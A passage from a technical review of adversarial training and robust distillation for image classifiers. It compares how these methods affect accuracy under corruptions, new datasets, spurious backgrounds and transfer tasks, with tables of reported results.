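Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the CIFAR-10 test images. Both networks had the same 28-layer wide residual architecture.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change (points) |
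|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 87.25% | −9.01 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | +23.40 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | +15.02 |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 68.81% | +14.53 |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | +12.14 |
| Speckle noise | 70.41% | 81.83% | +11.42 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | +9.40 |
| JPEG compression | 80.09% | 85.41% | +5.32 |
| Zoom blur | 80.46% | 82.79% | +2.33 |
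| Motion blur | 80.79% | 80.45% | −0.34 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56% | 83.55% | −1.01 |
| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | −2.47 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.00% | 81.75% | −4.25 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | −5.25 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | −7.88 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | −17.34 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% | +3.67 |

Adversarial training helped with all three kinds of noise and three of the five kinds of blur. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose even though clean accuracy fell by nine points, so the gain came from robustness rather than from a better classifier overall.

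Whether adversarial training improves average robustness to corruption depends on how the errors are averaged. Another common summary of the same results, the mean corruption error, divides the network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. By this measure the adversarially trained network did worse, scoring 108 against the ordinary network's 100. Ratios give great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. In fog, adversarial training raised the error from 10.03% to 27.37%, a ratio of 2.7, which outweighs the halving of the error on glass blur.

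#### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad changes of light and colour, while high frequencies describe fine detail. Relative to what natural images contain, noise alters fine detail much more than fog or a change of contrast does. Blur also mostly affects fine detail. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which helps when the fine detail is unreliable but hurts when the broad patterns are unreliable.

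To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each of the same overall size. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more resistant than the ordinary one at high frequencies but slightly less resistant at the lowest. When they added random noise containing only very low frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

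Placing a filter in front of the network to remove high frequencies reproduced much of the pattern without any adversarial training. With the filter, accuracy rose to 87.70% on glass blur and 89.29% on Gaussian blur, but fell to 81.91% on fog and 69.17% on contrast. This supports the idea that adversarial training helps on corrupted images at least partly by making the network ignore fine detail, which a much simpler method can also do.

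The explanation works less well for low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%, though they had expected it to rise. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images carry most of their content in the low ones.

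Adversarial training also did worse than AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training. AutoAugment averaged 86.13% accuracy on the corrupted images and 96.93% on clean ones, even with its brightness and contrast transformations removed to keep the comparison fair. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation.

### Re-collected photographs, video and drawings

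Corruptions are artificial changes to familiar images. Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to such changes carries over to unmodified images from new sources. They tested 204 ImageNet networks, including 78 with ordinary training and 86 with training or architectures meant to improve robustness.

ImageNet-V2 is a new test set that researchers collected the same way as the original. The next table compares some ordinary and adversarially trained networks on it. The attack figure is the average accuracy under four weak versions of projected gradient descent.

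| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.76% | 20% | +0.46 |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.52% | 24% | −0.28 |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising layers | Adversarial | 68.33% | 41% | −0.11 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 4/255 | Adversarial | 62.42% | 60% | +0.53 |
| ResNet-50, faster method | Adversarial | 60.49% | 57% | −0.03 |
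| ResNet-50, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial | 47.91% | 47% | +1.35 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled or tripled accuracy under attack but left effective robustness close to zero. The largest value, +1.35, is not far above the +1.01 of GoogLeNet, an older network with ordinary training. The adversarially trained versions were also much less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50, which reaches about 76%. Across all the networks trained in non-standard ways, the correlation between resistance to attack and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05.

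It was −0.26 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied scenes, positions and viewpoints. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) similarly found that error on attacked or corrupted images correlates with error under natural shift, but adds no significant information beyond the error on familiar data.

A feature that an attacker can easily manipulate may still be reliable when there is no attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes this distinction, which may help explain the ImageNet-V2 results. If such features work equally well in the old and new photographs, avoiding them does not help a network cope with this shift.

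#### Small changes between video frames

Adversarial training did better on a shift that resembles an attack. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips in which neighbouring frames look almost identical to a person. They first measured accuracy on one frame per clip, then counted a clip as correct only if the network classified all of up to 20 similar nearby frames correctly. The second measure resembles an attack because it depends on the network's worst result among small changes to an image, though these changes occur naturally.

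Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, meaning they lost less accuracy from frame to frame than their starting accuracy predicted. But their average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50, was −8.5 and −0.7 points on the same two sets, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more clips correctly.

#### Drawings and sketches

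The most favourable results come from ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Several adversarially trained networks had clearly positive effective and relative robustness on both. The best network on ImageNet-R had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so it was more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart despite being less accurate on photographs.

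This network also had layers that filter noise out of its internal features, so adversarial training may not fully explain its performance. AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition, gave a network 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest of any network trained without extra data. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points, compared with 11.2 for DeepAugment combined with AugMix, two methods that alter the training images without attacking the network.

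Taori and colleagues do not establish why resistance to attack helps here. The frequency explanation may be the reason. Drawings keep the broad shape of an object but lose much of its natural texture, and that loss would matter less to a network that already relies less on fine detail. Resistance to attack is still a poor predictor of effective robustness in general, since the correlation between the two on ImageNet-R was only 0.30.

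Networks can also be trained to withstand changes other than attacks with a fixed size limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using generative models to learn how natural conditions alter an image, then training classifiers to withstand those alterations. Under difficult natural conditions, these classifiers were as much as 20 to 30 points more accurate than leading adversarially robust ones. This suggests that the kind of change used in training matters a great deal, but not that adversarial training did worse than ordinary training.

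### Attacks on shifted images

Robust accuracy on shifted data is accuracy on images that come from a new source and that an attacker has also altered, whereas plain accuracy under shift is measured without the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured both in *OODRobustBench*, but mainly wanted to know whether resistance to attack persists when the data changes.

Li and colleagues' benchmark has 23 shifts in the data: four natural ones for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 corruptions. For each dataset, the overall score gives equal weight to the natural shifts and the corruptions. The benchmark also includes six shifts in the attack, which test networks on images like those in training but with attacks not used in training. Li and colleagues ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 networks, using an attack that gives similar results to AutoAttack and is about 32 times faster.

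The table shows some CIFAR-10 results under distribution shift. BDM, TRADES and FBF are versions of adversarial training, while CARD-Deck is a method for coping with image corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Robust accuracy, familiar data | Robust accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
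| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck had the highest accuracy on shifted data but almost no resistance to attack, so a network can cope well with these shifts without being adversarially robust. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation across the CIFAR-10 networks between robust accuracy on familiar data and ordinary accuracy on shifted data, and only a weak one on ImageNet.

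For most shifts, a straight line predicting networks' accuracy on shifted data from their accuracy on familiar data explained over 90% of the variation. The same was true when robust accuracy on familiar data was used to predict robust accuracy on shifted data. Adversarial training made some of these predictions more reliable. Under two kinds of noise, clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation in corrupted accuracy among ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but about 80% among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which reduces the damage that noise does and so leaves less room for networks to differ.

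Networks trained to resist attack became much less resistant when the data shifted. Robust accuracy dropped by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against max-norm attacks, 20 for those trained against Euclidean attacks, and 27 for ImageNet networks. BDM lost 18% of its ordinary accuracy but 37% of its robust accuracy. The method HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

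Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a network with perfect robust accuracy on familiar data and predicted that it would reach only 66%, 71% and 43% on shifted data in the three settings. These predictions are rough because they assume that the trends continue far beyond the existing networks, the best of which reaches about 71% on CIFAR-10. Still, they show that progress on familiar data carries over slowly. For fog on ImageNet, ten more points of robust accuracy on clear images come with about one more point on foggy ones.

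### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Fog, noise and drawings mainly change how an object looks, whereas correlation shift breaks the link between a label and a feature such as the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such features.

They begin with linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its features. Some features, called core features, determine the answer. Others, called spurious features, are only correlated with the core ones. For a model with weights θ and an attacker who may make a change of size ε, the worst-case squared error on one example is

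(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights for a Euclidean attack and the sum of their absolute values for a max-norm attack.

If a spurious feature is almost identical to a core feature in the training data, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each and make nearly the same predictions. Splitting the weight reduces its Euclidean length from 1 to about 0.71, which reduces the damage from a Euclidean attack by about 29%, because the attacker has to divide the change between two features. But if the two features stop being correlated at test time, half of the weight is on a feature that no longer predicts the label.

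Splitting the weight brings no such benefit against a max-norm attack, since the absolute weights add up to 1 either way. But a spurious feature that varies on a larger scale needs less weight. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ gives the same prediction, and the attacker can move that prediction only a third as far. Colour in Colored MNIST is such a feature.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks: ObjectNet, RIVAL10, Salient ImageNet-1M, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. The classifiers were less sensitive to the object and more sensitive to the background than ordinary networks were. The effect was stronger for networks trained against Euclidean attacks than for those trained against max-norm attacks, as the theory predicts. A general loss of accuracy would not by itself explain why reliance moved from the object to the background.

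They also found that a spurious correlation can improve resistance to attack if it still holds in the test data. This conflicts with the common view that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features. An image's background, for example, can be hard for an attacker to change and still mislead the network under distribution shift.

The effect is not universal. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how easily each feature separated the two classes. Separability here is the squared distance from a class's average to the midpoint between the classes, relative to the spread within each class.

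When the spurious correlation was moderate, max-norm perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data, where the correlation is absent, across a wide range of separabilities. When it was strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both max-norm and Euclidean perturbations lowered accuracy.

Wang and colleagues derived these results for a simplified procedure in which one classifier generates the perturbations and another trains on them. Standard adversarial training gave matching results, but all the experiments used artificial two-dimensional data. Separability is hard to measure in real images, so practitioners can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will increase a network's reliance on backgrounds.

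### Transfer to new tasks

Adversarially trained networks look better when they can learn from labelled examples of the new data. Salman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and adapted them to 12 other image classification tasks. In one test, they kept the features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, and in the other, they continued training the whole network. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for five of the tasks.

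| Task | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, adversarial | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With fixed features, the adversarially trained networks scored higher on all 12 tasks, by an average of 5.2 points. The two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of the gain. When the whole network was retrained, the adversarially trained networks' average advantage shrank to about 0.8 points, and they did slightly worse on two tasks. They were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in pictures.

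This happened even though the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy and resistance to attack each help transfer, but that increasing one usually reduces the other. To separate the two, they trained six architectures at the same strength, ε = 3. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12% and explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Clean accuracy therefore still predicts transfer well among networks that are equally robust.

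These results do not show that the networks would have coped with the new data without retraining. Retraining uses correct labels from the new task, whereas a test of distribution shift leaves the network unchanged. Salman and colleagues also chose the best attack strength for each task. They used separate runs for the choice and the final scores to avoid rewarding lucky runs, but someone facing an unexpected shift would have no labelled data to guide that choice.

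The best attack strength was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. Image resolution may be the reason. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have little fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet's size. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images from all 12 tasks to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with attack strength in much the same way on every task. Adversarial training thus seems to help transfer most when the new images contain little fine detail, much as it helped with blur and pixelation.

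## Do students of adversarially trained teachers do better under natural shift?

Some do, but resistance to attack seems to explain little of the gain. In the main test on new image domains, students of a partly adversarially trained teacher scored about two points higher than students of an ordinary one. The difference nearly disappeared when teacher and student were the same size. Students gained more from a teacher that had probably been trained on similar kinds of images, and those students had no resistance to strong attacks.

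### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined distillation with adversarial training. In their method, ARD, the teacher sees an ordinary image and the student sees an attacked version of it. The student learns to give the teacher's answer anyway. With g for the teacher's output and f for the student's, both at temperature T, the student minimises

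E [ α T² · KL(g(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) + (1 − α) · H(y, f(x)) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the student's loss on the correct label y. The second term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes that term.

If α is 1 and δ is zero, this becomes the student's loss in defensive distillation, apart from constants. ARD therefore adds attacked images for the student and a teacher that resists attack. Goldblum and colleagues tested both additions, using a ResNet-18 teacher and a smaller MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255.

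| How the student was trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, clean images | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary teacher, attacked images | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Adversarially trained teacher, clean images | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained teacher, attacked images | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| No teacher, adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave no protection, even at a temperature of 30. A ResNet-18 distilled into another ResNet-18 this way also scored 0%. Adding either of the two missing components gave substantial resistance, and adding both worked best.

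A student can gain robustness from its teacher without seeing any attacked images, but this transfer is fragile. When the correct labels received a weight of 5% in the loss, the student's accuracy under attack fell from 38.21% to 9.65%. A student of a larger adversarially trained network reached only 5.46%, and the same approach almost completely failed on CIFAR-100. Temperature mattered much less. Accuracy under attack ranged from 35.44% at T = 1 to 38.65% at T = 100, so the transfer does not depend on a high temperature.

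ARD does not need a larger teacher. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 44.46% accuracy under attack, and a second ResNet-18 that learned from it with ARD had 51.21%. The student was also three percentage points more accurate on clean images. But Goldblum and colleagues measured only clean and attacked accuracy, so their results do not show how these students handle sketches or fog.

### Later versions, tested on shifted data

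Two later papers used OODRobustBench, the benchmark that measures both ordinary and robust accuracy on shifted images. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) introduced IGDM, an addition to existing methods that trains the student to match both the teacher's output and how that output changes when the image changes. Adding IGDM to five methods on CIFAR-100 raised robust accuracy on shifted images by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The gain in ordinary accuracy on the same images varied more, from zero to 2.7 points.

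Lee and Chung studied why very robust teachers often produce weak students. With one distillation method, a teacher with 73.71% accuracy under attack produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%. The stronger teacher stayed highly confident on images that fooled the student, so its labels were almost hard. Students trained on such labels overfitted the attacked training images.

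Their 2025 method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), gives more weight to attacked images on which the teacher is uncertain. Each image's weight wᵢ is the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image. A variant, SAAD-C, also distils on clean images, mainly those with low weights. For n training images, its loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢ · Lᵢ + β · (1 − w̃ᵢ) · KL(g(xᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ)) ]

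Lᵢ is the loss of an existing adversarial distillation method, w̃ᵢ is the weight divided by its largest possible value, and β sets the strength of the clean term, which SAAD leaves out.

The table compares ResNet-18 students of the same robust teacher on CIFAR-10. RSLAD uses the teacher's probabilities both to generate the attacks and to label the images. AdaAD looks for altered images on which the teacher and student disagree most. In the table, IGDM means AdaAD with gradient matching added.

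| Method | Clean images | Shifted images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.39% | 73.92% | 40.79% |
| RSLAD | 83.83% | 74.97% | 40.57% |
| AdaAD | 85.04% | 74.36% | 43.27% |
| IGDM | 85.67% | 71.19% | 44.76% |
| SAAD | 83.69% | 74.47% | 50.35% |
| SAAD-C | 86.39% | 76.34% | 49.72% |

Students that resisted attacks better were not always more accurate under shift. SAAD was almost ten points more accurate than ARD under attack but only half a point more accurate on shifted images. Gradient matching improved AdaAD's resistance to attack but lowered its accuracy on shifted images by three points. RSLAD was slightly more accurate than plain SAAD on the shifted images, although Lee and Chung write that SAAD consistently outperforms earlier methods under dataset shift.

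SAAD-C did best under shift. It differs from SAAD only by adding a clean term, which is ordinary distillation on unaltered images. This term raised accuracy by 2.7 points on clean images and 1.9 on shifted ones, while accuracy under attack fell slightly. The gain under shift therefore looks like part of a general gain in accuracy.

Neither paper reports the accuracy under shift of a student trained without a teacher, so these results cannot show whether distillation helped. The original OODRobustBench scores cannot serve as the missing baseline, since they are far lower than Lee and Chung's at similar clean accuracy, probably because the two papers averaged the shifts differently.

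Research in 2026 has continued to focus on attacks, and the results below do not concern natural shift. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, proved in a theoretical model that a confident teacher can make a student memorise noise in images the student cannot learn to classify robustly. A teacher that is uncertain about those images avoids this. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) improved a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 0.44 points over the best earlier method, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.32 points. One version of the method in *CARD* (2026) improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, while two others improved some measures and worsened others.

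### Adversarial training of the last layer

*DAFT* (Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed specifically for natural shift. The method is based on the idea that ordinary training already learns useful features, but the network's last layer combines them badly. In one experiment, a network trained on wildlife photographs from one set of places was about 50% accurate on photographs from new places. Retraining only its last layer on a mixture of photographs from both raised this to 67.1%.

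They illustrated the problem with pictures of shoes and tops on coloured backgrounds. In training, tops had reddish backgrounds and shoes had greenish ones, but at test time colour was unrelated to the label.

| Training | Accuracy with the colour link | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 60% |
| Adversarial, whole network | 98.3% | 58% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial for the last layer | 99.5% | 64% |

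Only 2 of the ordinary network's 32 features followed shape closely, and most followed colour. Full adversarial training produced 8 shape features, but each followed shape less closely. The third approach keeps the features from ordinary training and changes only how much the last layer relies on each. The attacks mainly altered the background colour, so the last layer came to rely less on colour. This reduction depends on colour being easy to change, which it is not in Colored MNIST.

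#### From teacher to student

DAFT first trains a ResNet-152 teacher in the ordinary way, then fine-tunes its last layer on attacked images. At first, distilling this teacher brought little improvement. Adversarial training had made the top class stable under small changes but not the probabilities of the other classes, which the student also copies. An attack on a picture of a horse might leave "horse" on top while reversing the order of "dog" and "elephant". Nasery and colleagues therefore added a second term to the fine-tuning loss:

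max H(y, g(x̂)) + α · max KL(g(x) ‖ g(x̂))

Each maximum is over altered images x̂ within a small Euclidean distance of x. The second term, which penalises changes in any class's probability, left the teacher's accuracy almost unchanged but made its students better.

Fine-tuning had also made the teacher somewhat less accurate on familiar images. DAFT therefore uses the fine-tuned teacher's soft labels only for training images that the fine-tuned teacher classifies correctly, and the original teacher's labels for the rest. As in defensive distillation, the student is trained without attacked images.

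Nasery and colleagues tested DAFT on DomainBed, a standard collection of datasets for measuring accuracy on unseen domains. It includes PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet, VLCS (photographs from four different collections) and TerraIncognita (wildlife pictures from different camera locations). The table shows average accuracy over these five datasets. All students started with weights pretrained on ImageNet.

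| Student | Ordinary training | Full adversarial training | Plain distillation | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 58.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 61.4% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.3% | 61.2% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% |

Full adversarial training helped only ResNet-18, and only because of an odd result on TerraIncognita, where it raised accuracy from 40.8% to 56.5%. None of the larger networks improved on that dataset. Plain distillation helped every student, and DAFT added 0.5 to 2.4 points.

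For four of the students, the ablations make it possible to roughly divide the gain. The figures below are in percentage points of average accuracy on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome.

| Student | Gain from plain distillation | Further gain from the fine-tuned teacher | Further gain from using both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
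| ResNet-101 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Here, plain distillation helped less as the student approached the teacher in size, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found for two ResNet students. The fine-tuned teacher raised the accuracy of three of the four students by about two points. It was only about 1.5 points more accurate than the ordinary teacher on these datasets, so most of its advantage passed to the students.

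The results on iWildCam, another set of wildlife pictures, were similar without ImageNet pretraining. A ResNet-18 scored 44.9% with ordinary training, 50.7% with plain distillation and 54.3% with DAFT. Full adversarial training lowered its accuracy to 41.2%.

The DomainBed scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Nasery and colleagues chose settings such as the temperature and attack size using held-out pictures from each domain, including the one they later tested the student on. They tried 32 combinations for every method, so this way of choosing settings does not obviously favour DAFT.

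#### Teacher and student of the same size

The last row of the DomainBed table is especially relevant to defensive distillation because the student and teacher have the same architecture. Distilling an ordinary ResNet-152 into another ResNet-152 raised average accuracy on new domains by about two points. The gain was 4.7 points on TerraIncognita, 2.3 on OfficeHome, 1.8 on PACS, 1.2 on VLCS and 0.4 on DomainNet.

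This gain is much larger than the half point or less in Stacey and Rei's text experiments. It is unlikely to be due to chance, at least on TerraIncognita and OfficeHome, where the gains were about eight times their standard errors over five runs. Extra training doesn't explain the gains either, since the distilled and undistilled networks both trained for 10,000 steps.

The procedure still differs from defensive distillation. The teacher trained at a normal temperature, and the distillation temperature was between 2 and 8, so the student's logits should not have become unusually large. Nasery and colleagues did not report accuracy on the training domains, so the student may have been a better classifier on all domains.

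Replacing the ordinary teacher with DAFT's two teachers added only another 0.5 points, and none of the five differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.08 to 0.45). For networks of equal size, soft labels seem to have helped, but there is no clear evidence that adversarial training did.

### Distillation from CLIP with altered images

In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a large version of CLIP as the teacher. It had learned from a far wider range of images than the students, which trained only on ImageNet photographs and altered versions of them.

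Their method, discrete adversarial distillation, makes the altered images in three steps:

1. Change a photograph slightly in the direction that increases CLIP's error.
2. Pass the result through an image generator, which replaces each part with the closest entry in a fixed visual codebook and redraws the picture.
3. Keep the new picture only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.

With Q(x′) for the redrawn picture, the student minimises

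H(y, f(x)) + KL(g(x) ‖ f(x)) + KL(g(Q(x′)) ‖ f(Q(x′)))

In ARD, the student learns to match the teacher's output for the original image, whereas here it learns to match CLIP's output for the altered image. Zhou and colleagues call methods such as ARD "defensive distillation", although these methods use attacked images and the original defensive distillation does not.

The table shows results for ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that researchers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The second row shows an earlier method that makes altered images by attacking the student itself.

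| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher, ordinary images | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| No teacher, images from attacks on the student | 81.5% | 47.3% | 34.8% | 30.2% |
| Images from attacks on CLIP, correct labels only | 80.2% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| CLIP's soft labels, ordinary images | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| CLIP's soft labels, images redrawn without an attack | 80.9% | 49.3% | 34.9% | 24.0% |
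| ARD's loss, images from attacks on CLIP | 80.1% | 55.6% | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Full method | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |

On ImageNet-R, CLIP's soft labels and the adversarially altered images each raised the student's accuracy by about 12 points when used alone, and together they raised it by nearly 26. Redrawing the images without an attack did not help on ImageNet-R, so the gain from the altered images depended on the attack. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, so the student did not just become a better classifier overall.

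Soft labels on the altered pictures seem to help. CLIP classifies all of these pictures correctly, so only its probabilities can add information beyond the correct label. But part of the 13-point difference between the third row and the full method comes from distillation on the ordinary photographs. Having CLIP label the altered picture instead of the original also helped, as the comparison with ARD shows. Goldblum and colleagues tried the same change with small attacks and found that it lowered both clean and attacked accuracy.

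#### A teacher that has seen more

CLIP's advantage probably comes from its training data, which Zhou and colleagues describe as covering many real-world shifts. ImageNet-R is much more familiar to a model trained on pictures from across the internet than to a student trained on photographs. Zhou and colleagues also distilled other teachers into a ResNet-50, using soft labels on ordinary images. The two ImageNet teachers in the table were trained with special methods meant to improve robustness.

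| Teacher of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet | 80.0% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Discrete ViT trained on ImageNet | 79.3% | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| CLIP | 77.8% | 47.0% | 32.3% |

The ImageNet teachers improved the student about as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. CLIP improved it by less than two points on ImageNet but by almost eleven on ImageNet-R. In defensive distillation, the teacher is trained only on the student's own training images, so it can't pass on anything learned from other images.

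The benefit was much smaller on shifts that are also less familiar to CLIP. For ViT-B, the full method lowered corruption error on ImageNet-C only from 54.5 to 53.2, while the method that attacks the student itself lowered it to 44.7. Distillation from CLIP on ordinary images raised it to 61.5.

The students also did not become robust to strong attacks. A ResNet-50 trained with the full method scored 51.6% on ImageNet-R, up from 36.1%, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Passing the attacked pictures through the generator removes the precise small changes that adversarial training relies on, so the attack served mainly to create more varied training pictures.

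Distillation from CLIP continues to improve without this step. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains a student to copy how CLIP's representations relate to one another. Its students scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher on ImageNet variants than students trained with an earlier CLIP distillation method, and did better on corrupted images.
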